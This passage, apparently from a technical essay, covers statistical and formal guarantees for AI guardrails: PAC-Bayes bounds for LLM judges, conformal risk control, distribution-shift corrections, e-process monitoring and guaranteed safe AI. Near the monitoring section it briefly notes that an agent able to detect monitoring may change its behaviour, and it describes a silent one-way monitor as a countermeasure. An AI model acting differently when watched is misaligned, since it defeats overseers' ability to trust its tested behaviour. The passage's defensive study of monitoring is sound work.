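The fit is so narrow that the original value often falls outside all nine draws. *Validating uncertainty propagation approaches for two-stage Bayesian spatial models using simulation-based calibration* (2025) explains that a U shape like this means the computed posterior is too narrow, and a hump in the middle means it is too wide. A lopsided histogram indicates bias. Astronomers use this check on networks that infer the properties of gravitational lenses, as in *Deep inference of simulated strong lenses in ground-based surveys* (2025).

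Each histogram tests one quantity, and *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) stresses that the choice of quantity determines which errors the check can detect. The factorised fit fails for x₁ but passes for x₁ − 0.63x₂, which has a variance of about 0.26 under both the fit and the exact posterior. An approximation that returns the prior whatever the data passes for every parameter, because the original value and the nine draws then all come from the prior. Testing a quantity that also depends on the data, such as the likelihood, would reveal the error.

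The check also tests only the computation, as the paper that introduced it, *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018), points out. If the real data come from a process outside the model, a flat histogram on simulated data gives little assurance about inferences from the real data. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) reports that a network trained only on simulations gives uneven ranks on held-out data with known parameter values.

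The amount of computation required is a further obstacle for world models. A network that does inference on data in its prompt can handle 1,000 simulated datasets quickly, but a predictor that learns from the data through training would need a separate training run for each one. Developers could do this for small versions of the system, but they would then have to argue that the result carries over to the large one.

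### Error bounds for variational fits

A variational fit comes with a number that might seem to certify it. Let L be the average of ln(prior × likelihood / Q) over theories drawn from the fit Q. If m(data) is again the prior-weighted average likelihood, then

ln m(data) = L + KL(Q‖P_n).

Sampling from Q gives an estimate of L, and raising L brings Q closer to the posterior. But L alone doesn't give the divergence, because m(data) is unknown. Bounding the divergence also requires an upper bound U on ln m(data), and the divergence is then at most U − L.

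Simulated data can provide such a limit, because the theory that generated a dataset is an exact draw from that dataset's posterior. Averaging ln(prior × likelihood / Q) over such draws gives at least the average of ln m(data). In the two-variable example, this method limits the divergence to at most 4.26 nats, but the true value is 0.83. The limit is also an average over simulated datasets, so it doesn't apply to the real one.

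To use a limit on the divergence, an operator must convert it into an error in probability. Pinsker's inequality implies that the probabilities Q and P_n assign to any event differ by at most the square root of half the divergence. For a divergence of 0.83 nats, that bound is 0.64, which is too large to be useful with a threshold of 0.3. Under the same inequality, a margin of 0.02 requires a divergence of at most 0.0008 nats.

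Rare harms need even tighter bounds. If a fit leaves out theories with a total posterior weight of 0.0005 and is otherwise exact, its divergence is only about 0.0005 nats, so it meets that requirement. But if those are the only theories that predict a catastrophe from some action, the risk is zero under Q but may be as high as 1 in 2,000 under P_n.

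## Guarantees from test data that do not assume the model is true

A gap between Q and P_n matters because it can lead to wrong answers about the world. People can also look for wrong answers directly by testing the system on cases with known outcomes and counting its mistakes. Bounds based on these counts treat the system as a black box, so they hold whether or not the model class contains the truth, and however far Q is from P_n.

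### Counting failures on held-out cases

Suppose a guardrail makes a dangerous mistake on a proportion p of cases, and testers draw n cases independently from the same source as the cases it will handle in use. The probability that it makes no dangerous mistake on any of the n cases is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−np). If p is 3/n, this is about 5%. After n clean trials, the testers can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. At confidence 1 − δ, the bound is ln(1/δ)/n.

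A few mistakes loosen the limit without ruining it. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, give a general version. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rate p is either no higher than the observed rate r or satisfies

kl(r‖p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n,

where kl is again the divergence between two coins with these biases. Ten mistakes in 10,000 trials give an upper limit of about 0.2%, twice the observed rate.

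The testers must finalize the network and its threshold before they look at the test cases, draw those cases from the distribution the guardrail will face, and label each outcome correctly. Good records can show that the network and threshold were finalized first, and an audit can catch many wrong labels. It is harder to check that the test cases come from the right distribution, because the cases the guardrail faces may change once the system is in use.

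Developers can easily break the first premise by accident. Someone who tries 1,000 versions of a guardrail on the same cases and keeps the best one may have picked one that did well by luck. Dividing δ equally among the versions makes the limit valid again, because the chance that any of the 1,000 limits fails is still at most δ. For a version with no mistakes, the limit rises from 3/n to ln(1,000/0.05)/n, or 9.9/n.

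### Why testing stops short of very low rates

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. If a person needs a minute to judge whether each trial ended in harm, labeling them all takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A large company could pay for that work, but some requirements are much stricter than one failure in a million.

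In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider software whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must be at most 10^(−9), a typical standard for aircraft. Its average time to failure is 10^10 hours. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

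Developers can fix bugs as they find them and extrapolate the improvement, but reaching the standard may still take impractically long. In one program that Butler and Finelli examine, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six rounds of fixes. If that trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years because it would so rarely cause a failure.

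An AI guardrail may be easier to test than an aircraft. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day in service and testers can run an input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a first failure drops to 1.3 years. A network can likewise take only a second to answer a question that comes up once a day. But testers also have to determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. To check a prediction of harm, they may have to wait for the outcome.

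Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the observer's probability of a further t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). The software therefore has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours without a failure, so a median time to failure of a billion hours requires a billion hours of testing without a failure.

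A strong prior can shorten the test, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, the target is a median time to failure of a million hours and the test lasts a thousand hours, so the observer essentially has to believe in the million-hour median before the test begins. A developer's record adds only limited confidence. If all ten earlier products met their targets, an observer who started with no opinion gives the next one an 11/12 probability, or 92%, of meeting its target.

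Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, so the repaired version must run for a long time without failure before people can trust it as much as the old one. Retraining a network can change its behaviour much more widely than a typical bug fix does, so each new version needs its own test.

### Certifying a network on its own training data

Labelled examples of harm are scarce, and each one that testers hold back is one fewer for training. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") avoid this trade-off by using the same examples to train the model and to compute the bound.

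Let P be a distribution over predictors that someone fixes before seeing the n cases, and let Q be any distribution chosen afterwards. Draw a predictor from Q. Its expected error rate is R̂(Q) on the n cases and R(Q) on new cases from the same source. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every Q at once:

kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)] / n.

If Q puts all its weight on one trained network h, the term KL(Q‖P) is simply ln(1/P(h)).

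The bound is valid for any prior. In the example of the 1,000 guardrail versions, each version received an equal share of δ. With a prior, the shares can be unequal, and network h receives δ × P(h). The shares still add up to δ, so the chance that at least one network's bound fails is at most δ. A poor prior gives the trained network a tiny share, which makes its bound loose but still valid.

The Bayesian error budget, ln(1/w), has a similar form, but w is the prior weight of the true theory, which nobody knows. P(h) is the prior weight of the developer's network, so anyone with the network file and the prior can calculate or at least bound it.

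A PAC-Bayes bound can still be much looser than a bound from a held-out test. Suppose n is 1,000,000, the KL term is 5,000 nats, the network makes no errors on the sample and δ is 0.01. The right-hand side of the PAC-Bayes bound is then 0.00501, so the error rate on new cases is at most about 0.5%. A held-out set of the same size, on which the network also makes no errors, gives a limit of about 5 × 10^(−6), roughly a thousand times lower. A KL term of 5,000 nats is already small for a network, since it corresponds to a description of about 900 bytes.

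R(Q) is the average loss of predictors drawn from Q one at a time, whereas a Bayesian system averages their predictions. Under squared error, the average prediction does at least as well as the drawn predictors do on average, so the bound also holds for the Bayesian system. Log loss is harder to handle because it has no upper limit, and the bound needs one.

### The newest bounds for language models

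A bound is vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than guessing. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models that people use in practice, with up to 70 billion parameters. Earlier bounds had covered only heavily compressed models that wrote poor text.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds the loss in predicting the next token, a word or part of one. In a typical case, the bound limits the loss on new data to about 1.8 nats per token above a training loss of about 2. Random guessing would give a loss of about 11. Here, new data means the same contexts as in the training text with only the next token redrawn, so the bound does not cover new documents.

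*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) tightens such bounds by finding shorter descriptions of networks. A student network generates candidate training texts, and a teacher network selects among them. Anyone who knows the student's starting point and the selections can rebuild the student, so the description only needs to record the selections. These take few bits when the two networks nearly agree, however many parameters the student has. The resulting bounds are the tightest yet for models with billions of parameters, and they improve as the models grow.

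Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) certify performance on tasks in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They first train a strong teacher on problems with checkable answers, then train a far more compressible student to imitate it. The student has 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, its guaranteed accuracy is 6 to 11 percentage points below its measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. The guarantee covers only new problems from the same source as the training problems.

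Lamb and colleagues' work is the closest to a guardrail. They certify judges, which are language models that label another model's replies as safe or unsafe. They start from an existing judge and train only a tiny adjustment to it. The prior gives higher weight to adjustments with shorter descriptions. For one judge with eight billion parameters, the smallest adjustment takes 80 bits: two for each of 32 layers and 16 for a shared scale. The table shows the range across five judges, using the tightest bound for each.

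| Benchmark | Labelled cases for training and certification | Measured error | Guaranteed error (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14–20% | 36–40% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13–20% | 26–31% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 14–28% | 18–32% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16–21% | 17–23% |

On BeaverTails, the guaranteed error rate is nearly as low as the measured one, so better mathematics would hardly improve it. Lowering the guardrail's 17% error rate would require a better judge. The standard method of adjustment, which takes between 0.8 and 28 million bits, produces judges with error rates of 14% to 15% on BeaverTails, but its bounds are vacuous, so developers give up some accuracy to get a certificate.

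On the two smallest benchmarks, a held-out test gives a tighter guarantee than PAC-Bayes once developers hold back about 10% of the data, and on Aegis about 1% is enough. PAC-Bayes is most useful when labels are so scarce that developers can't spare even this much for testing, but that is also when its dependence on the prior matters most. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that the number of possible prompts is so large that an uninformative prior can make the bound vacuous for small samples.

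The guarantee assumes that the original judge is independent of the cases that certify its adjustment. This may not hold, because the benchmarks are public and companies train language models on much of the public internet. Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware of any overlap between the benchmarks and the judge's training data. A certificate for a real guardrail should use cases that nobody published before the original judge was trained.

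### Choosing a threshold with conformal methods

Held-out tests and PAC-Bayes both measure the error of a given rule. Conformal prediction works in the other direction, by adjusting the rule until it meets a chosen error level. To predict a number, such as a patient's change in blood pressure, the common "split" version has four steps:

1. Train a predictor on one part of the data.

2. On each of the n remaining cases, record how far the prediction was from the outcome.

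3. Sort these errors and take the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up and α is the acceptable failure rate.

4. For a new case, report the prediction plus or minus that error.

With 19 remaining cases and an α of 10%, k is 18. The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint distribution. Ignoring ties, the new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 18, so the reported range contains the outcome with at least that probability. This works with any predictor, although a poor one gives wide ranges.

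Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the idea from ranges to other kinds of loss, which makes it suitable for a guardrail. Suppose the guardrail blocks every action whose estimated harm is at or above a threshold. A miss is a harmful action that it allows. An operator can set the threshold as follows:

1. Collect n past actions with known outcomes and run the world model on each.

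2. For each possible threshold, count the misses.

3. Choose the highest threshold for which (misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Suppose 20 of 999 past actions caused harm, and the operator wants α to be 0.5%. The world model's seven lowest estimates for the harmful actions were 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.11, 0.16, 0.22 and 0.27.

| Threshold | Misses | (Misses + 1)/1,000 | Acceptable at 0.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
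| 0.27 | 6 | 0.7% | No |
| 0.22 | 5 | 0.6% | No |
| 0.16 | 4 | 0.5% | Yes |
| 0.11 | 3 | 0.4% | Yes |

The operator chooses 0.16, so the probability that the next action is both harmful and allowed is at most 0.5%. If the next action were already in the log, the operator could choose the threshold from all 1,000 cases so that at most five were misses. By exchangeability, the next action is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its chance of being a miss would be at most 5 in 1,000. The operator doesn't yet know the next action's outcome, so the rule counts it as a miss, which can only make the threshold stricter.

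Harms also differ in severity. If each miss has a loss of at most B, the condition becomes

n/(n + 1) × average loss + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The guarantee does not depend on the world model being right. The 0.5% limit would hold even if the model's estimates were random numbers between 0 and 1. The fifth-lowest estimate for a harmful action would then average 0.24, so the guardrail would block about 76% of harmless actions. With a better world model, the guardrail can block fewer harmless actions at the same limit.

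### What the threshold does not guarantee

In the example, 0.5% of all actions is a quarter of the harmful ones. An operator can run the same procedure on the 20 harmful cases alone to limit the share of harms that are missed. A 10% limit allows one miss in the log and lowers the threshold to 0.04. Twenty cases are too few for a 1% limit, which needs at least 99 because 1/(n + 1) must be at most 1%. Likewise, a limit of one miss per million actions needs a log of at least 999,999 actions, even if the guardrail would have caught every harm in it.

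*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over the calibration data as well as the new case. Each operator, however, has only one log. If many operators each drew a log of 999 actions and followed the rule, about 44% would have a true miss rate above 0.5%, and about 5% would have one above 0.9%. An operator who wants a limit on one particular guardrail's miss rate, with a stated probability that the limit is wrong, can test the chosen threshold on fresh cases.

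The procedure also assumes that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. This holds if the loss counts only harmful actions that the guardrail allows, but it can fail if blocking can also hurt someone, as when a doctor urgently needs to know whether two drugs are safe together. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then be close to its maximum, whatever α is. They restore the guarantee by scoring each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This still requires the strictest setting to have an acceptable loss, and blocking everything may not be acceptable for the doctor. More recent work includes *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which applies the approach to how an agent chooses its actions.

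All these methods, including held-out tests and PAC-Bayes, need labelled outcomes, and a log may not contain the right ones. A log can include an action's outcome only if someone carried out the action. If an earlier guardrail blocked the riskiest proposals, the log has no outcomes for them, and the remaining cases are not exchangeable with the proposals the new guardrail will face. If the labels come from a record of harms, the bound covers only recorded harms.

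### Averages and individual cases

A guarantee about average performance can hold even when performance on some cases is very poor. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for the effect of a drug. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

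A guarantee of 95% coverage for each patient, given that patient's age, symptoms and history, would be better, but Barber and colleagues review a proof that no useful method can provide it without assumptions about the distribution. When the features vary continuously, any method with this guarantee must give ranges of infinite expected length for almost every patient. No earlier patient was exactly like the new one, so the data can't rule out that outcomes change abruptly in a tiny region around the new patient. A range that is valid in every possible world therefore has to allow for any outcome.

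*Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for estimating an average outcome given the features. These results are directly relevant to guardrails because the probability that a given action causes harm is the average of a variable that is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't.

It may be enough to protect every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A simple way to do this is to limit failures to 0.5% of all patients. The method can then fail for at most 5% of any such group, even if all the failures fall within it. This makes the ranges much wider, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better when it must protect every possible group of that size. For a guardrail, keeping misses below 0.5% in every group that makes up 1% of actions would mean keeping them below 0.005% overall, which takes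 at least 19,999 labelled actions.

Guarantees for groups are easier to get if people choose the groups in advance. An operator with enough labelled harms in chemistry, medicine and finance could calibrate a separate threshold for each. With 20 such groups, keeping the share of missed harms below 1% in every group requires at least 99 harmful cases in each, or 1,980 in total. Barber and colleagues also give a method for overlapping groups, such as all patients similar to a given one, which works well if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. Within each group, however, the guarantee still holds only on average.

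### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can object that these bounds give no assurance about the cases that matter most. Suppose one request in a million asks whether to mix two industrial wastes that together give off a toxic gas. A guardrail that always allows this request but is otherwise perfect has a 37% chance of passing a test of a million cases without a mistake. If it passed, the testers would correctly report with 99% confidence that its failure rate is below 5 in a million, but this bound would not help someone who asked about the wastes. A world model that has learned chemistry might predict the toxic gas.

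The objection is right that the bounds do not cover each action separately, whereas Proposition 4.5 from the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues does, including new actions. The impossibility results do not contradict the proposition, because it assumes that the model class contains the true theory and that the prior gives that theory enough weight. Any guarantee about each case needs an assumption of this kind, and a test on ordinary requests cannot confirm it. Littlewood and Strigini accept strong prior beliefs in principle but insist that they need a scientific foundation.

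The two approaches can work together. In the conformal procedure, the world model ranks actions by danger, and the labelled cases set the threshold for calling an action dangerous. A good ranking may catch some new dangers, but the limit on average misses holds even if the ranking is poor.

Testers can also test how well a world model handles novelty by withholding whole kinds of cases. For example, they could remove every record of one type of chemical reaction from the training data, train the model, and then test it on that type. The bounds still apply, but n is now the number of reaction types instead of the number of individual cases. If the model passed the tests on all 300 withheld types, chosen at random, its failure rate on new types from the same source would be below 1% with 95% confidence. This would be much better evidence about the wastes than a million routine requests, provided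 that their reaction resembles the withheld types. Independent tests may need a separate training run for each withheld type, which would be expensive.

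## Safety arguments built from separately checkable claims

A test on withheld reaction types is good evidence about new types only if the new types come from the same source as the withheld ones. This condition is premise 5, that deployment resembles the data, and every guarantee so far depends on some version of it.

Suppose an AI planner at an industrial waste plant proposes mixtures, and a guardrail blocks those it predicts will give off toxic gas. Before the plant opens, engineers draw 5,000 of the planner's proposals at random and test each in a small sealed vessel, including those the guardrail blocks. None of the approved mixtures produces gas above a warning level, so with 99% confidence, the guardrail wrongly approves at most 0.092% of proposals. The plant then signs a contract with a paint factory, and the share of proposals that involve solvents rises from a tenth to half. The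 0.092% bound no longer applies, because it was calculated for the earlier mix of proposals. PAC-Bayes and conformal bounds also stop applying when the mix changes like this.

The Bayesian bounds that hold at every sample size allow the observations to change over time, so a theory in the class can include the new contract. This seems to avoid the problem, but it requires a smaller α, because the extra bits needed to describe the change lower the theory's prior weight. Specifying which of a million steps brings the change takes about 20 bits, which makes the true theory's weight, and so the permitted α, about a million times smaller.

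In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues write that their framework turns the problem of moving from training to deployment into the optimisation problem of making Q match P_n. This is true of their safety theorem, which measures danger using P_n, but matching P_n doesn't help the plant if P_n is wrong about solvents.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that people should assume such shifts will occur, partly because powerful AI creates new situations. For example, a self-driving car might complete a million miles safely, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

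### Reweighting old cases

If the engineers know how the proposals have changed, they can give more weight to the kinds that have become more common. Each solvent trial now gets a weight of 5, and every other trial gets a weight of 5/9. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) describes *weighted conformal prediction*, which applies such likelihood ratios to the errors on calibration cases and so restores the guarantee for the new mix.

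The drawback is weaker evidence. No kind of proposal has become more than five times as common, so the failure rate is at most five times the old limit, or 0.46%. A test of 1,000 cases would have given the same limit. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) mentions a more optimistic rule of thumb for the effective sample size, which divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. For the plant, this gives 1,800 cases.

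The two calculations can differ much more. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example where one small group grows from about 0.05% of cases to 1%, so the ratio is about 21 for that group and 0.99 for everything else. A bound based on the largest ratio is as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller, while the rule of thumb implies a loss of only a sixth of the set. The paper also extends its finite-sample guarantees to estimated ratios.

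Reweighting requires that the relationship between inputs and outcomes stay the same, and that every kind of input in deployment also be possible in the calibration data, as *KMM-CP* (2026) sets out. The engineers can estimate how common solvents are from the planner's proposals, without new trials. But they can't tell from the proposals whether a mixture still gives off the same gas. If a supplier changes a solvent's formula and keeps the label, the weights stay the same and the limit may be wrong. Reweighting also can't make up for the absence of a type of waste that never appeared in the trials.

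People can also allow for any shift in the distribution up to a stated size. Suppose the old and new distributions never differ by more than one percentage point on the probability of any event. The limit of 0.092% then becomes 1.092%. Almost all of the new limit comes from the allowance, which someone still has to justify.

### Adjusting the rule as outcomes arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about the shift. They replace the fixed error level α in conformal prediction with a tolerance α_t that changes after every outcome:

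α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the last range missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss makes the next range wider, and a success makes it slightly narrower. If the tolerance falls below zero, the range includes every possible outcome, so the next prediction can't miss. This keeps the tolerance between −γ and 1 + γ, and it follows that for any sequence of data and every T,

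|miss rate over T steps − α| ≤ (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ)/(Tγ).

In the experiments, α is 10% and γ is 0.005. With these values, the bound guarantees a miss rate within 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps and within 1.8 after 10,000. On stock-market volatility, the method did well for all 12 stocks tested, while a version with a fixed tolerance failed for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

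This finite-sample guarantee needs almost no assumptions, but it covers only the average over time. Suppose a guardrail uses the same rule to keep harmful approvals at 0.5% of actions, with γ and the starting tolerance both at 0.005. After 10,000 actions without a miss, the tolerance has risen to 0.255. The guardrail could then allow 52 harmful actions in a row before the tolerance fell below zero and made it block everything, and its miss rate over all actions would still be about 0.5%.

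The operator can prevent this by capping the tolerance at its starting value. The guardrail then approves at most two harmful actions in a row, and the upper limit on the average still holds. However, after two such approvals in a row, the guardrail blocks about the next 200 actions.

Controlling the average miss rate too tightly also makes a method's ranges less accurate. A perfectly calibrated method with a 10% chance of missing at each step will typically make about 1,000 misses in 10,000 steps, give or take 30. To hold the total much closer to 1,000, a method must keep making its ranges too wide or too narrow. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that this loss of accuracy appears when the permitted deviation of the average shrinks faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. With a looser limit, a method can protect against arbitrary shifts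 and still learn at the usual rate if the data are independent and identically distributed.

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) studies coverage over shorter periods. Its bounds apply to coverage at a particular time only under the further assumption that coverage changes smoothly with the tolerance.

### Monitoring with an e-process

The plant can also watch for signs that its original limit no longer holds. A near miss occurs when the guardrail approves a mixture and the gas in the sealed vessel passes the warning level. The trials support a near-miss rate of at most 0.1% of proposals, and a rate of 1% would worry the engineers.

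An e-process is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis, and it stays valid no matter when one checks it. Here the hypothesis is that the near-miss rate is at most 0.1%, and the measure starts at 1. A near miss is ten times as probable at a rate of 1% as at 0.1%, so each near miss multiplies the measure by 10. Each proposal without a near miss multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. When the measure reaches 100, an alarm sounds and the plant stops for an investigation.

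If the true rate is 0.1%, the average multiplier is

0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 0.991 = 1,

and at lower rates it is below 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, even if the engineers check after every proposal for years.

If the true rate is 1%, the logarithm of the measure grows by an average of

0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905 = 0.0141 per proposal.

The alarm threshold is ln 100, or 4.605, so reaching it takes roughly 330 proposals. At 40 proposals a week, that takes about eight weeks, with about three near misses.

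This monitor is poor at detecting smaller increases. The measure tends to shrink at any true rate below about 0.39%, so at 0.3%, three times the limit, the alarm has at most a 36% chance of ever sounding. The engineers can run a second measure that compares 0.1% with 0.3%, and average the two. The false-alarm limit still holds, and a rate of 0.3% triggers the alarm after roughly 4,100 proposals. At a rate of 1%, the alarm comes about 50 proposals later than with the first measure alone.

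A long clean record also delays the alarm. After 1,000 proposals without a near miss, the original measure has fallen to about 0.0001. If the near-miss rate then jumps to 1%, the alarm takes about 970 more proposals to go off. Starting a new monitor every month shortens the delay, but the twelve monitors started in a year have a combined false-alarm probability of up to 12%.

Monitoring helps only if failures have visible precursors and the early losses are tolerable. The plant can tolerate three near misses in a sealed vessel. If it counted deaths instead, and tested a rate of one per million proposals against an actual rate of one per 100,000, the alarm would sound only after about 330,000 proposals and three deaths. For a catastrophe that comes without warning, the alarm would be too late.

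An agent that can detect monitoring may also change its behaviour. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, suggest a silent monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions and of readings from its surroundings through a one-way channel. The agent can't write to the monitor's records, and the monitor reports to people by a separate route.

### Using only the prior beliefs one can defend

Suppose a shutdown program closes a plant's vents when a sensor detects gas. Littlewood and Strigini showed that an observer with no initial opinion about such a program's reliability needs very long tests to become confident in it, while an observer with a strong prior may be relying mostly on that prior.

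In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence can support, such as the probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Many priors fit these beliefs, so the assessor updates all of them on the test results and reports the least favourable answer. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) credits Bishop and colleagues with introducing the method, which prevents dangerously optimistic claims.

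Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many more tests this caution requires. Suppose the program must have a 99% probability of working the next 46 times it is needed. With a uniform prior over the failure rate, 4,602 tests without a failure are enough, since 4,603/4,649 is 0.990. This prior gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to failure rates below 1 in 10,000, and 1 in a million to rates below 1 in a million. An assessor who accepts only those two probabilities, and not the rest of the prior, needs 46,861 tests without a failure, about ten times as many.

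The worst prior in this case puts nearly all its weight on a failure rate of about 1 in 4,200, because a much less reliable program would almost certainly have failed during the tests, and a much more reliable one would not weaken the claim.

Evidence that a program has no faults can reduce the number of tests needed. Strigini and Povyakalo considered an assessor who has some confidence that a program is fault-free and assumes nothing else about its failure rate. If that confidence is 90% and the program has passed 460 tests, the worst-case probability that it works the next 46 times is 99.6%. A uniform prior over failure rates gives only 90.9%. But a single failure reduces the worst case to zero, because it shows that the program has a fault, and a faulty program might be arbitrarily unreliable.

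*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes this result and related work by Zhao and colleagues, who use tests to build confidence that a system is free of faults. Ninety per cent confidence may be reasonable for a short program with a machine-checked proof, but it would be hard to defend for a neural network that judges chemical hazards. These calculations also assume independent tests, and Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect.

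### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proofs and quantitative bounds to whole AI systems. Their framework, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three components:

- A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a guarantee, which others can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

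For the shutdown program, the world model might include the claims that gas reaches the sensor at least five seconds before it reaches the vents and that the vents take two seconds to close. The specification is that no gas leaves the vessel. The verifier could be a program that checks a proof covering every possible sequence of sensor readings.

Bengio co-authored the framework, which includes an approximate Bayesian posterior over theories among its candidate world models. The paper ranks verifiers by the strength of their guarantees, from level 0 to level 10. Probabilistic inference that converges in the limit is at level 6. Level 8 requires a bound on how much remains uncovered after a finite run, and Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need at least this level. But their definition of guaranteed safe AI accepts asymptotic guarantees, so a system could meet the definition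 without having a guarantee they consider strong.

Proofs about complicated systems can be very long, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI may be able to do much of the work of finding them. A checking program of a few hundred lines can verify such a proof, so nobody has to read it. The empirical premises are harder to establish. Unlike a theorem about numbers, a proof that gas stays in a vessel depends on measurements of how fast real vents close.

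The main programme built on the framework is Safeguarded AI, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds and Dalrymple led at first. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI for this work because general models were gaining the necessary abilities sooner than expected. The leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections in infrastructure such as power grids.

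The programme moved the £18 million it had set aside for specialised AI into tools for modelling and verification. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis (Ammann, May 2026), explains that trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions as proofs scale up, so people most need to audit these. The thesis also includes plans for monitors that check whether new observations are consistent with the world model.

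Other researchers are trying to measure the gap between a model and the world, or find the limits of verification. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model together with a simpler model suitable for proofs, and cites methods for measuring the error that simplification introduces. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that any fixed, sound verifier fails to certify some compliant cases once they are complex enough. Such a verifier is still safe to use because it never approves a case that breaks the rules, and designers can reduce the number of compliant cases it blocks by keeping their systems simple.

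### Does a proof about a model apply to the world?

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how errors in the world model weaken a safety proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.001 guarantees only a 37% probability of safety, and guaranteeing 99% requires an ε of 0.00001. Showing by testing that ε is that low, with 95% confidence, would take about 300,000 checks of the model without an error, however long or careful the proof is.

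Critics doubt that anyone can build an accurate enough model for the harms that matter most. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker argues that some proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker broadly supports using AI to write formally verified software, but does not see it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

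Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. They add that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

The reply about explicit assumptions gives a good reason to write assumptions down, even when nobody can prove them. The argument from powerful AI is weaker. An AI's success would show that it had an accurate model, but a verifier needs a model that people have reason to trust. A safety proof also has to cover every route the AI might take, while the AI only needs to be right about one route to its goal to carry out a plan.

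How well a safety claim can be checked therefore depends on the system. Engineers can measure how fast a vent closes thousands of times, but they can't do the same for an AI's effect on a society. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes quantitative verification as promising, but states that current models and methods can't provide strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems.

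### An example argument for a narrow guardrail

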